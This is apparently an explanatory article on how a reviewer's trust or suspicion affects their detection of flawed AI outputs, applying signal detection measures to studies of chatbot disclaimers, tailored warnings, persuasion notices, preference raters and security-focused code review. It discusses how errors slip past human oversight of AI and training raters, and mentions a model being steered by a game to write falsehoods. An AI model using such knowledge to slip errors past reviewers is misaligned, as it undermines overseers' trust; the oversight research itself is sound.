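# Reviewer Stance and the Detection of Flawed AI Outputs

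## How a flaw gets past a reviewer, and how to tell sharper judgment from harsher judgment

Reviewer stance is the expectation and aim that a person brings to judging an AI system's output. It ranges from trusting to skeptical and can come from an instruction, a general opinion of AI, or experience with the system. Stance matters because people now check a great deal of AI work and miss many of the errors in it. Asking reviewers to be more suspicious may make them better at finding errors, or it may only make them reject more outputs, whether or not they are flawed.

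Suppose an AI model drafts a brief on a company's quarterly results from the official filing. The brief gives revenue of $840 million, net income of $76 million and an operating margin of 18 percent. The first two figures are right, but the filing shows operating income of $101 million, so the margin is really 12 percent. A trusting reader sees three plausible numbers in clean prose and passes the brief on. A skeptical reader opens the filing, calculates the margin and sends the brief back. A second skeptic distrusts the brief without opening the filing, and sends it back along with four accurate ones that arrived the same morning. Both skeptics rejected the flawed brief, so that result alone can't show which of them found the error.

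### Who does the checking

Preference raters check a model's answers while it is still in training. They score answers or choose between them, and developers train the model on the results. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers build a reward model, a program that scores any answer. They commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and they fit the scores to raters' actual choices. Then, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, they tune the language model so that preferred answers become more probable and unfavored ones less so. A rater who picks a fluent answer with a false figure over a clumsy correct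 one therefore lets that error through and also nudges the model toward more answers of that kind.

Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and that both can be wrong. Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and many applications also collect a thumbs up or down from users. AI models supply preferences too, though Lambert says their share is unknown for the latest systems. Human workers are still involved at Anthropic, whose 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging them through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

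Auditors look for serious flaws outside the training process. Some are external evaluators, such as those whose findings inform Anthropic's launch decisions, while others work on systems already in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organizing human oversight, describes a system that rates job applicants from video. One overseer checks individual applicants for poor audio or an accent that may spoil the AI's evaluation. Another watches for shifts in suitability ratings between groups of applicants, and compliance staff decide whether a reported problem is truly one of fairness. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the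 research results as mixed.

Anyone who uses a chatbot is also a reviewer, at least in principle. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9 percent of users said they regularly check the answers, 34.6 percent said they only sometimes do, and 35.5 percent said they rarely or never do.

### How a reviewer comes to trust or suspect

Researchers manipulate reviewer stance in quite different ways, and the word "skepticism" tends to cover all of them. A general warning, such as the small print under a chat window, is a statement that outputs may contain errors, without specifying which outputs or what kind of error. A targeted instruction directs reviewers to a particular kind of flaw, for example by asking them to recompute every ratio from the filing. A provenance label states that an AI or a person produced the work, and readers draw their own conclusions. A prior expectation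 is the reviewer's belief about how accurate the system is, which may come from a published accuracy figure, a long-held view of AI, or having recently seen the same system fail.

A reviewer who already knows that AI makes mistakes learns almost nothing from a general warning. An accuracy figure helps the reviewer estimate how many flaws to expect, but not where to find them. A targeted instruction helps the reviewer decide where to look, which is a reason to expect different results from it than from the other two.

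Two well-known biases affect how reviewers judge AI outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give contrary evidence too little weight. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act names this danger. F-Secure explains that the bias arises because checking takes effort, accepting does not, and fluent, confident output makes people less vigilant whether or not it is accurate. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. A reader who believes the system is excellent will find reasons to excuse an odd figure, while one who thinks AI is rubbish may find "errors" in a brief that has none.

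### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

A researcher has to look at sound outputs as well as flawed ones to tell a careful reviewer from a merely hostile one. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of flawed outputs the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs the reviewer flags. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so they add no further information.

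Signal detection theory turns H and F into two more useful quantities, sensitivity and response bias. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose the theory as a framework for people who oversee AI. They define sensitivity as how well someone can detect errors, and response bias as the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence.

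In the model behind the arithmetic, each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Sound outputs give little on average and flawed ones more, but the two groups overlap. Each group is represented by a bell curve of the same width, with the flawed curve further to the right. The reviewer flags every output whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centers.

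Nobody can see these curves directly, but H and F are enough to recover them, with the help of a function called z. It converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, one with its center at 0 and a standard deviation of 1: z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the center, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is roughly 1, and z(0.16) is roughly −1. (In a spreadsheet the function is NORM.S.INV.)

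Now measure the threshold t from the center of the sound curve. F is the area of that curve beyond t, so t = −z(F). The flawed curve sits d′ further to the right, which makes H the area beyond t − d′, and so z(H) = d′ − t. Combining the two gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and, since c is t − d′/2,

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. The higher c is, the more evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an output.

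### One hundred answers, three readers

Suppose a trusting reader and two skeptics each review the same 100 AI answers, 20 of which are flawed. The trusting reader flags 8 of the flawed answers and 4 of the 80 sound ones, so the hit rate H is 0.40 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.05. The corresponding z-values are −0.25 and −1.64. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.39, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of 0.95.

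| Reader | Flawed answers flagged (of 20) | Sound answers flagged (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 8 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 84 |
| Skeptic A | 14 | about 15 | 1.39 | 0.17 | about 79 |
| Skeptic B | 14 | 4 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 90 |

Skeptic A has become harsher. A catches six more flaws than the trusting reader but also raises about eleven more false alarms, and A's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones has not changed. More than half of A's flags land on sound answers, and A gives fewer correct verdicts overall than the trusting reader. This can still be worthwhile where a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm. Skeptic B has become sharper, catching the same six extra flaws without raising any extra false alarms.

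Researchers who show participants only the 20 flawed answers will record 8 catches for the trusting reader and 14 for each skeptic. They will conclude that skepticism works, but they will be unable to tell skeptic A from skeptic B. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* about tests of how well job candidates work with AI. They write that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, and they propose placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalizing candidates who change them.

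In the table, Skeptic B's criterion, c, is lower than the trusting reader's (0.56 against 0.95), although both flag the same share of sound answers. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves right when the flawed curve does. A fall in c therefore does not by itself show that a reviewer has become harsher. That judgment also requires d′ and the false-alarm rate.

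Small samples are a worse problem. With 20 flawed and 80 sound answers, a single reader's d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.37, so B's lead of 0.78 could easily be luck if it came from one person on one occasion. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also cause trouble, because z is infinite there. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual fix, which is to add one half to the number of flags and one to the number of items. A reader who flags none of the 80 sound answers then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.5/81, about 0.006. Peh and colleagues also advise estimating sensitivity across several test items.

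Some researchers avoid the bell curves and report other measures. Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use A′ for sensitivity, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect, and B″ for bias. By their formula for A′, the trusting reader scores 0.81, Skeptic A 0.84 and Skeptic B 0.90. Skeptic A looks slightly sharper than the trusting reader on A′ but no sharper on d′. This is a reason to be wary of small gains in sensitivity that appear on only one measure.

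Many preference raters choose between two answers rather than flagging flaws, so harshness that would change an auditor's record considerably may not affect their choices. If a rater compares a flawed answer with a sound one and judges only by the evidence of a flaw, becoming equally more suspicious of both does not change which one the rater picks. The probability of picking the sound answer then depends only on d′, and is about 84 percent at a d′ of 1.39 and about 94 percent at 2.17. These figures are idealized, because real raters also weigh clarity, tone and length.

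### How suspicion could sharpen judgment, and where it cannot

Laboratory work on perception gives some reason to expect Skeptic A more often than Skeptic B. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, showed 30 people half-second bursts of striped patches and asked whether the stripes leaned left or right on average. An arrow indicated the likelier answer and was correct two times in three. It appeared either before the burst or half a second after it, so only the early arrow could have improved perception. The late arrow moved the criterion more (a gap of 0.82 between left and right arrows, against 0.46 for the early one), and the two did not differ in their effect on d′. Expectation had changed how people decided without changing the sensory evidence they used.

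Criterion shifts may even reduce sensitivity (d′). *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* cites several studies in which d′ dropped when people adopted a biased criterion, although it describes the assumption that expectation leaves d′ unchanged as standard.

This may not apply directly to reading AI output. Bang and Rahnev's participants got a single half-second look, while someone reviewing a brief can reread it and open the filing. Stance can therefore change the evidence a reviewer has by changing what they do before deciding. This can happen in at least three ways.

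The simplest explanation for why a warning might help is that reviewers who expect errors take more time. They may read more slowly and redo the calculations, and so notice inconsistencies they would miss in a quick reading. But a warning may not make raters spend more time, particularly if they have a quota to meet.

Checking against an outside source should do more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test on briefs much like the one above, covering revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, with errors deliberately added to the drafts. The reviewer, an AI model, could look up only a limited number of lines in the companies' statements. Each limit was tested on 25 flawed drafts. The reviewer caught none of them with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. Detection rose clearly with access to the source, though these figures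 are hit rates only and aren't direct evidence about people.

The remaining way to raise d′ is to direct attention to the right place. With its single lookup, the AI reviewer chose the faulty line 32 percent of the time, about twice the 15 percent expected by chance. Bang and Rahnev think attention also explains the earlier experiments in which expectation seemed to raise d′, because the cues in those studies also showed people which features mattered. *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* found that sensitivity rose most at the location a cue had marked, with no significant differences among the unmarked locations, while bias followed the cues in a more graded way. Incentives seem to show a similar split. *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making* reports that rewards tied to a place changed sensitivity, whereas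 rewards tied to a particular response changed the criterion. These experiments used flashes on a screen, so they offer only an analogy for reviewing text, but they suggest that "check the margins" might raise d′ for margins and do little for anything else, while a bonus for every flaw reported would mostly increase the number of reports.

None of these approaches helps if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to see the flaw and can't get it. An operating margin of 18 percent is ordinary, so the wrong brief and a right one look the same to a reader without the filing. The two curves coincide, and d′ is zero. Such a reader can raise the hit rate to 70 percent only by flagging 70 percent of the sound briefs too. The AI reviewer with no lookups was in this position, and so is the overseer who sees one job applicant at a time when the flaw is a gap in ratings between groups.

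This is partly why organizations usually give oversight to experts in the field, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes. The paper also cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, "epistemic access" (being able to know what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions. An instruction to be skeptical affects the reviewer's intentions. It improves epistemic access only if it leads the reviewer to consult an available source.

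### Three questions for every experiment

A difference in detection counts as an effect of a warning only if the researchers chose at random who got the warning, because people who already distrust AI differ in other ways from people who don't. A tax lawyer may be suspicious of a chatbot's tax advice because she knows enough to see its mistakes, and then her high hit rate is due to her knowledge.

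To tell sharper judgment from harsher judgment, a reader needs to know how reviewers judged sound items as well as flawed ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the correct ratings. Both rates are needed to calculate the experts' sensitivity (d′, about 1.13) and response bias (c, about 0.72).

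It also matters whether a study measured detection or only attitude, because a warning can lower people's stated trust in a system without helping them find a single extra error. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5 percent of users said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, roughly three times the share who said they regularly do it. Even when reviewers detect errors, their actions can fail to reflect it. The *EduPanel* experts disagreed far more with the planted errors than with the correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings at nearly the same rate, 21 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right.

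## A one-line warning that the answers may be wrong

The most common attempt to make AI users more skeptical is a line of small print near the chat window. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a warning on people who rated both true and false answers. Ratings of both are needed to tell whether a reader is better at detecting errors or just judges every answer more harshly.

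The study used 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for whether language models repeat common human falsehoods. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each question: a genuine answer, a minor falsehood and a major falsehood. The researchers checked the genuine answers against outside sources. To get the false ones, they set up a game that the model would win by producing falsehoods, with subtle changes of detail for the minor version and substantial, noticeable changes for the major one. For example, the genuine answer gives Napoleon's height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor falsehood as 5 feet 4, and the major falsehood as 7 feet 2.

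In January 2024, 419 people in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, each read 18 answers, six of each kind. A random 212 of them saw a warning beside every answer, modeled on ChatGPT's own: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The other 207 saw no warning. Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning "unsure". A rating of 1 or 2 counts here as flagging the answer. The d′ columns are calculated from the published rates, pooled across participants.

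| Answers | Flagged, no warning | Flagged, warning | d′, no warning | d′, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 8.6% | 8.0% | – | – |
| Minor falsehoods | 25.3% | 31.8% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Major falsehoods | 48.4% | 57.4% | 1.32 | 1.59 |

The warned group caught more falsehoods without raising more false alarms. Their average rating of genuine answers was 4.00, against 3.98 without the warning, and the margin of error on that difference is about a tenth of a point. This matches the pattern of Skeptic B, the reader who got sharper, on a smaller scale.

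The warning lowered ratings of false answers more than ratings of genuine ones (p = .008), but this effect was very small, with a partial eta squared of about .01. Partial eta squared is the variance an effect accounts for divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance, so the warning's selective effect comes to about 1 percent. The difference between genuine, minor and major answers has a partial eta squared of .59. The warning lowered the average rating by 0.16 points for minor falsehoods and 0.26 points for major ones. Warned readers still failed to flag two thirds of the minor falsehoods.

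The warning changed their use of the buttons even less. They disliked 30 percent of minor falsehoods, up from 25 percent without the warning, and 52 percent of major ones, up from 44 percent. The share of genuine answers they disliked stayed at 10 percent. Likes and shares did not change significantly. The warned group still liked 49 percent of the minor falsehoods, so training a model on those likes would reward the errors.

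### Sharper, or only more emphatic?

Nahar and colleagues conclude that the warning improved discernment without causing blind skepticism. But their main analysis compares average ratings, which can mislead, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. An average depends both on which answers a reader doubts and on which numbers the reader uses to express doubt.

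Suppose a reader rates ten genuine and ten false answers. She believes seven of the genuine ones and three of the false ones, and she gives a 4 to each answer she believes and a 2 to each one she doubts. A warning then makes her more emphatic, so she gives a 1 to every answer she doubts and a 5 to a few of those she believes.

| | Ten genuine answers | Average | Ten false answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
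| Before | seven 4s, three 2s | 3.4 | three 4s, seven 2s | 2.6 |
| After | three 5s, four 4s, three 1s | 3.4 | one 5, two 4s, seven 1s | 2.0 |

She doubts the same ten answers as before. Yet her average rating for genuine answers has not changed, while her average for false ones has dropped, which is the pattern Nahar and colleagues found. Higham and colleagues give a more formal version with a seven-point scale and two bell curves that are always one standard deviation apart. The gap between the average ratings is 0.997 when the reader uses the whole scale, 1.184 when the reader becomes stricter, and 2.180 when the reader gives mostly 1s and 7s.

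Their remedy is the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every possible cutoff on the scale. The area equals the chance that a reader rates a random true item above a random false one, counting ties as half. It varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

The objection does not explain away the warning's effect, because the flagging rates above ignore the difference between a 1 and a 2 and still rose only for falsehoods. But those rates depend on treating "unsure" as acceptance. If "unsure" counts as a flag instead, d′ rises from 0.59 to 0.69 for minor falsehoods and from 1.20 to 1.33 for major ones. These gains are about half as large as before, and with a rough standard error of 0.07 to 0.08, neither is clearly above zero. So part of the improvement came from readers who already had doubts and became more willing to flag an answer instead of choosing "unsure".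 An approximate ROC area, using both cuts, shows similarly small gains. Readers rated the genuine answer above a minor falsehood in about 63 percent of pairs without the warning and 65 percent with it, and above a major falsehood in about 76 percent without it and 80 percent with it.

So the warning probably did improve judgment a little on these answers. It is harder to say whether it would help with ordinary AI errors, because the falsehoods here were embellishments produced on request. The instructions for minor ones suggested "an exciting twist", and the results contain phrases like "surprisingly" and "contrary to popular belief". A reader can catch these by their tone, but an ordinary error such as a wrong operating margin has no change in tone to give it away.

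The mix of answers also made the warning look more effective than it would in everyday use. Two thirds of the answers were false, so participants soon saw fabrications that confirmed the warning. Someone who asks a good model routine questions sees the same warning beside one correct answer after another, and has good reason to stop believing it.

Nahar and colleagues expected their result to hold for newer models, partly because larger versions of GPT-2 had written only slightly more credible fake news than smaller ones, but that is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

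### Later tests with stronger models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran the closest study to a replication, using GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw the model's advice, which was good or bad at random, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a standing disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. Others saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it.

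These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but largely by reducing reliance on all advice, which is Skeptic A's pattern. Of the three, only the disclaimer improved what Bo and colleagues call appropriate reliance (following the model when it is right and oneself when it is not), and only on the reasoning questions. An improvement on one of two tasks is weak support for the sharpening that Nahar and colleagues reported.

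The warning made no clear difference to medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. Whichever diagnosis a student chose, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 percent of the time without the warning and 15.9 percent with it.

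The title claims more than the experiment can support. Both diagnoses fitted, so there was no flaw to catch and switching was not a mistake. The estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or doubled them. Kıyak and colleagues' explanation is that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. This seems plausible, and it would also mean that the same warning affects suspicious readers less than trusting ones.

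Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this literature in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and judge that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they cover. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims they then read.

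### Warnings that name the problem

A warning might do more if it identified what was wrong. Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, tested this with a chatbot that answered questions from an American history textbook. Participants took an 18-question multiple-choice quiz with the chatbot's help. A third of its answers were correct, a third contained subtle errors or biased wording, and a third contained errors meant to be obvious. One group saw no warning, one saw ChatGPT's standard warning, and one saw a warning that the system generated from the specific problem in each answer.

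| Correct quiz answers | No error | Low-level error | High-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard warning | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored warning | 100% | 89% | 81% |

Only 18 people took part, so these apparently large gains are uncertain. The percentages are consistent with six people per group and 36 responses per cell. If so, the tailored warning led the standard one by three responses on low-level errors and four on high-level ones. Zhu, Chang and Kuik report a significant difference among the three groups (p = .006) and expect similar results in a larger sample. But with six people per group, one or two good history students could account for much of the difference.

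A more basic problem with the comparison is that readers with a tailored warning did not have to find the flaw, because the system had already found it. One participant asked why a system that could warn them about an error couldn't just give the right answer. Such a warning tests the error detector at least as much as the reader, and it can help only with flaws the detector catches.

A description of where a system tends to fail offers more modest help, because the reader still has to look for the errors. Blanchard and colleagues consider such descriptions promising but say the evidence is still limited. They cite a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the descriptions improved error detection across three kinds of task.

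The largest recent experiments do show a strong effect from a short text, though on persuasion, not factual error. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which had instructions to change their minds. Without a warning, participants' attitudes moved about 8 points out of 100 toward the model's position. A short notice beforehand cut this movement by 48 percent. The notice said that language models make mistakes, and also that people can prompt them to persuade and that they may present only one side of an issue.

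This is much more specific than "may contain errors" because it names a motive and a technique. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the model would argue added little. The reduction was 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general notice alone.

General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the protection was specific. But every model in both experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments could not show whether the notice would also make people wrongly distrust a balanced account. The notice may have taught people to recognize slanted arguments, or it may have made them harder to persuade with any argument, including a good one. Orchinik and Rand call for work on making people "more discerning rather than more generally skeptical".

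### Why a fluent falsehood may raise no alarm

A general warning leaves readers to notice the errors themselves. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, studied what happens in the brain when readers notice an error and when they miss one. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 27 people as they checked descriptions of pictures. Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and said whether the two matched. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had written the 120 sentences, half of which contained an error. Participants judged 84 percent of them correctly.

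When participants caught an error, they responded more strongly to the wrong word than to a correct one. The difference appeared within about a tenth of a second and continued through later stages that neuroscientists associate with attention, meaning and reanalysis. When participants missed an error, their response did not differ significantly from their response to a correct word. A program trained on the recordings could distinguish caught errors from correct words well, with an ROC area of up to 0.94 for single words. For missed errors, the area was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

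Zhu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent errors don't trigger mental fact-checking. Their data don't establish this, because they did not vary fluency. A participant who never noticed how many cups were in the picture had no basis for spotting a wrong number, however well or badly the sentence read. With 27 participants and few missed errors, the researchers could also reliably detect only medium-to-large differences, so they may have overlooked a weak signal.

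These participants were already looking for errors in every sentence, as a warning is supposed to make readers do, and some errors still passed as ordinary words. Nobody has yet run the experiment with and without a warning. But if missed errors generally feel like correct text, a reader who waits for something to look odd before checking will keep missing them, however wary. Some people do work this way. In a survey of 1,503 American adults, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), 11 percent of those who gave a usable answer about whether and how they check AI output said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know.

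### Whether the warning wears off

The evidence that people stop reading a warning they see every day is surprisingly poor, though we might expect them to. Nahar and colleagues' participants saw the warning for about 15 minutes, whereas a preference rater may see one for months.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) attributes the weakness of AI disclaimers partly to habituation and "banner blindness", but the study did not vary how often people saw one. Its 52 respondents read short advisory texts, with a disclaimer in various positions or none, and rated how much the disclaimer influenced them. Its position made no significant difference to their ratings. Texts with no disclaimer still received an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.23 to 3.40 for texts that had one, which suggests that such self-reports are very weak evidence.

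A classroom experiment offers slight evidence that a warning's effect does not fade quickly. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave students in a database course a GPT-4 tutor. For half of the students, the tutor ended every reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. On a question where the tutor often misled students, 42 percent of those who saw the reminders kept their original answer, compared with 36 percent of the others. The researchers say only that reminders "may" reduce overreliance, and the experiment covered a single assignment.

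Kelley and colleagues nonetheless advise developers against vague, repeated warnings, because 70 percent of respondents already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also preferred an instruction to a vague warning. When they marked up sample notices, "Verify the results" drew four favorable marks for every unfavorable one, while "AI can make mistakes" drew one and a half. These marks show preferences, and Kelley and colleagues did not test whether either wording helps anyone find an error. Several respondents wanted to know how to check the results.

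## Code reviewers told to look for security flaws, or told that an AI wrote the code

Software developers routinely check one another's work, so they are useful subjects for testing messages more specific than small print. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change, comments on particular lines, and either approves the change or asks for corrections. Researchers have tested two kinds of message on these reviewers: an instruction to look for security flaws, and a label that attributes the code to an AI.

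### Asking for security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) gave 150 developers the same 160 lines of Java, which handled sign-ups for a web service. About 71 percent had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. If a database query failed, the program copied the whole query into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

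The researchers assigned the developers at random to four groups. One group received no special instruction. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, condensed from a list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The other had seven questions, all relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

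| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61 percent for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent.)

The plain instruction raised detection by 43 percentage points for the logged password and 40 points for MD5. The general warning that Nahar and colleagues tested raised flagging by at most 9 points. The gap is wide, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

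With the instruction, the probability that a reviewer found at least one of the two flaws rose about threefold, from 24 percent (8 of 33 uninstructed reviewers) to 72 percent (84 of 117 reviewers in the other three groups). Braz and colleagues write in their abstract that the probability increased eight times, which is impossible because eight times 24 percent is more than 100 percent. Their figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of reviewers who found at least one flaw divided by the number who found neither, which gives 8/25, or 0.32, for the uninstructed reviewers and 84/33, or 2.55, for the others. Dividing 2.55 by 0.32 gives about 8.

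A threefold increase is still large, but 357 of the 522 people who opened the study's link never finished it, which is one reason for caution. If different kinds of people dropped out of each group, the remaining groups may not be comparable, despite random assignment. The researchers found no significant differences in experience between the remaining groups.

### What the hit rates leave out

All these figures are hit rates. Braz and colleagues did not report how many harmless lines reviewers criticized, and every reviewer saw flawed code, so there is no false-alarm rate for calculating d′ or c.

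However, reviewers in this experiment scored a hit only if they identified the particular flaw in a comment or a checklist answer. Rejecting the change simply out of distrust would not have counted. Harshness alone is therefore unlikely to explain a rise from 3 to 46 percent.

Some of the increase may still reflect a greater willingness to speak up. Three uninstructed reviewers said catching the MD5 problem was not their responsibility, and one assumed somebody else would do a security assessment. Such a reviewer could notice MD5 and say nothing. But when uninstructed reviewers explained why they had missed the logged password, they mostly said they had been concentrating on other things (nine mentions) or had overlooked the line (six). One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

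The experiment also can't show whether the instruction made reviewers more likely to miss other kinds of bugs, because the researchers had deliberately removed other design and coding problems from the change. Attention is limited, and a reviewer who focuses on passwords may have less for everything else. A team that counted only security findings would not notice if its reviewers started missing other bugs.

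### Why the checklists added so little

With the plain instruction, 46 percent of reviewers found the logged password, the same share as with either checklist. On MD5, reviewers with the tailored checklist did seven points better than those with the plain instruction, but with 41 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 21 points. The data are therefore compatible with the tailored checklist helping quite a lot or doing some harm. The checklists produced no significant improvement, but these results don't establish that checklists don't work.

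The reviewers' explanations suggest why any benefit was small. Some had spotted the flaws before they turned to the list, and a few read it only after finishing their review or ignored it. Others lacked the knowledge to answer the questions correctly. One reviewer "wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable" and had judged it a good choice, and someone who believes that will confidently answer yes when asked whether the program uses a secure algorithm.

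Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 called it helpful, and several said it made them reread code they had skimmed. But the checklist groups were no better at finding the logged password than reviewers given only the plain instruction, which may have led people to reread the code just as often.

Checklists could also reduce false positives, a benefit this design could not detect. Braz and colleagues cite a student experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which readers with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false positives as readers without one. They also cite other experiments in which checklists made no difference to the number of defects found. Fewer false positives would improve d′ even if the hit rate stayed the same.

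### The trouble with a second look

An earlier experiment by the same research group had a similar-looking result but is weaker evidence. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 developers review code for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone inserts database commands into an input. For the other 66, the code wrongly accepted a negative number, which let users gain an unintended benefit.

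In the first review, 52 of the 80 developers (65 percent) found the injection flaw and 14 of the 66 (21 percent) found the number flaw. The researchers then asked all the developers about their security knowledge and habits, told them the code contained a vulnerability without saying what type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the injection flaw, and 7 of the remaining 52 found the number flaw.

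The warning may not account for all 20 discoveries. Everyone who received it also got more time with code they had already read, and had just answered a set of questions about security. No group took a second look without a warning, so there is no way to know how many would have found the flaw anyway.

The significance test doesn't solve this problem. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who changed in one direction with the number who changed in the other. Only people who had missed the flaw needed to look again, so nobody could go from finding it to missing it. The reported p-value of about .00002 is what the test gives for 20 gains and no losses.

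The warning may also have worked partly by lowering the reviewers' criterion for reporting a flaw. Some of those who reported the injection flaw on the second look said they had noticed it the first time but hadn't been confident it was a problem.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, an error in handling an unusual case. In the first review, 76 developers found it, and nobody newly reported it in the second. If extra time had been the main cause of the discoveries, a few new reports of the bug would have been likely too, so the focus on security probably did matter. The lack of new reports is also the best hint in either experiment that such a focus has a drawback, since people looking for a vulnerability reported nothing else. Eight of the developers who missed the number flaw explained that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, which gave them little reason to keep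 looking.

The 2022 experiment avoids the problem of the second look because each group reviewed the code only once. Its instruction to concentrate on security was also more realistic than a promise that every program contains a security flaw, which nobody could honestly make to an auditor.

### From human code to AI code

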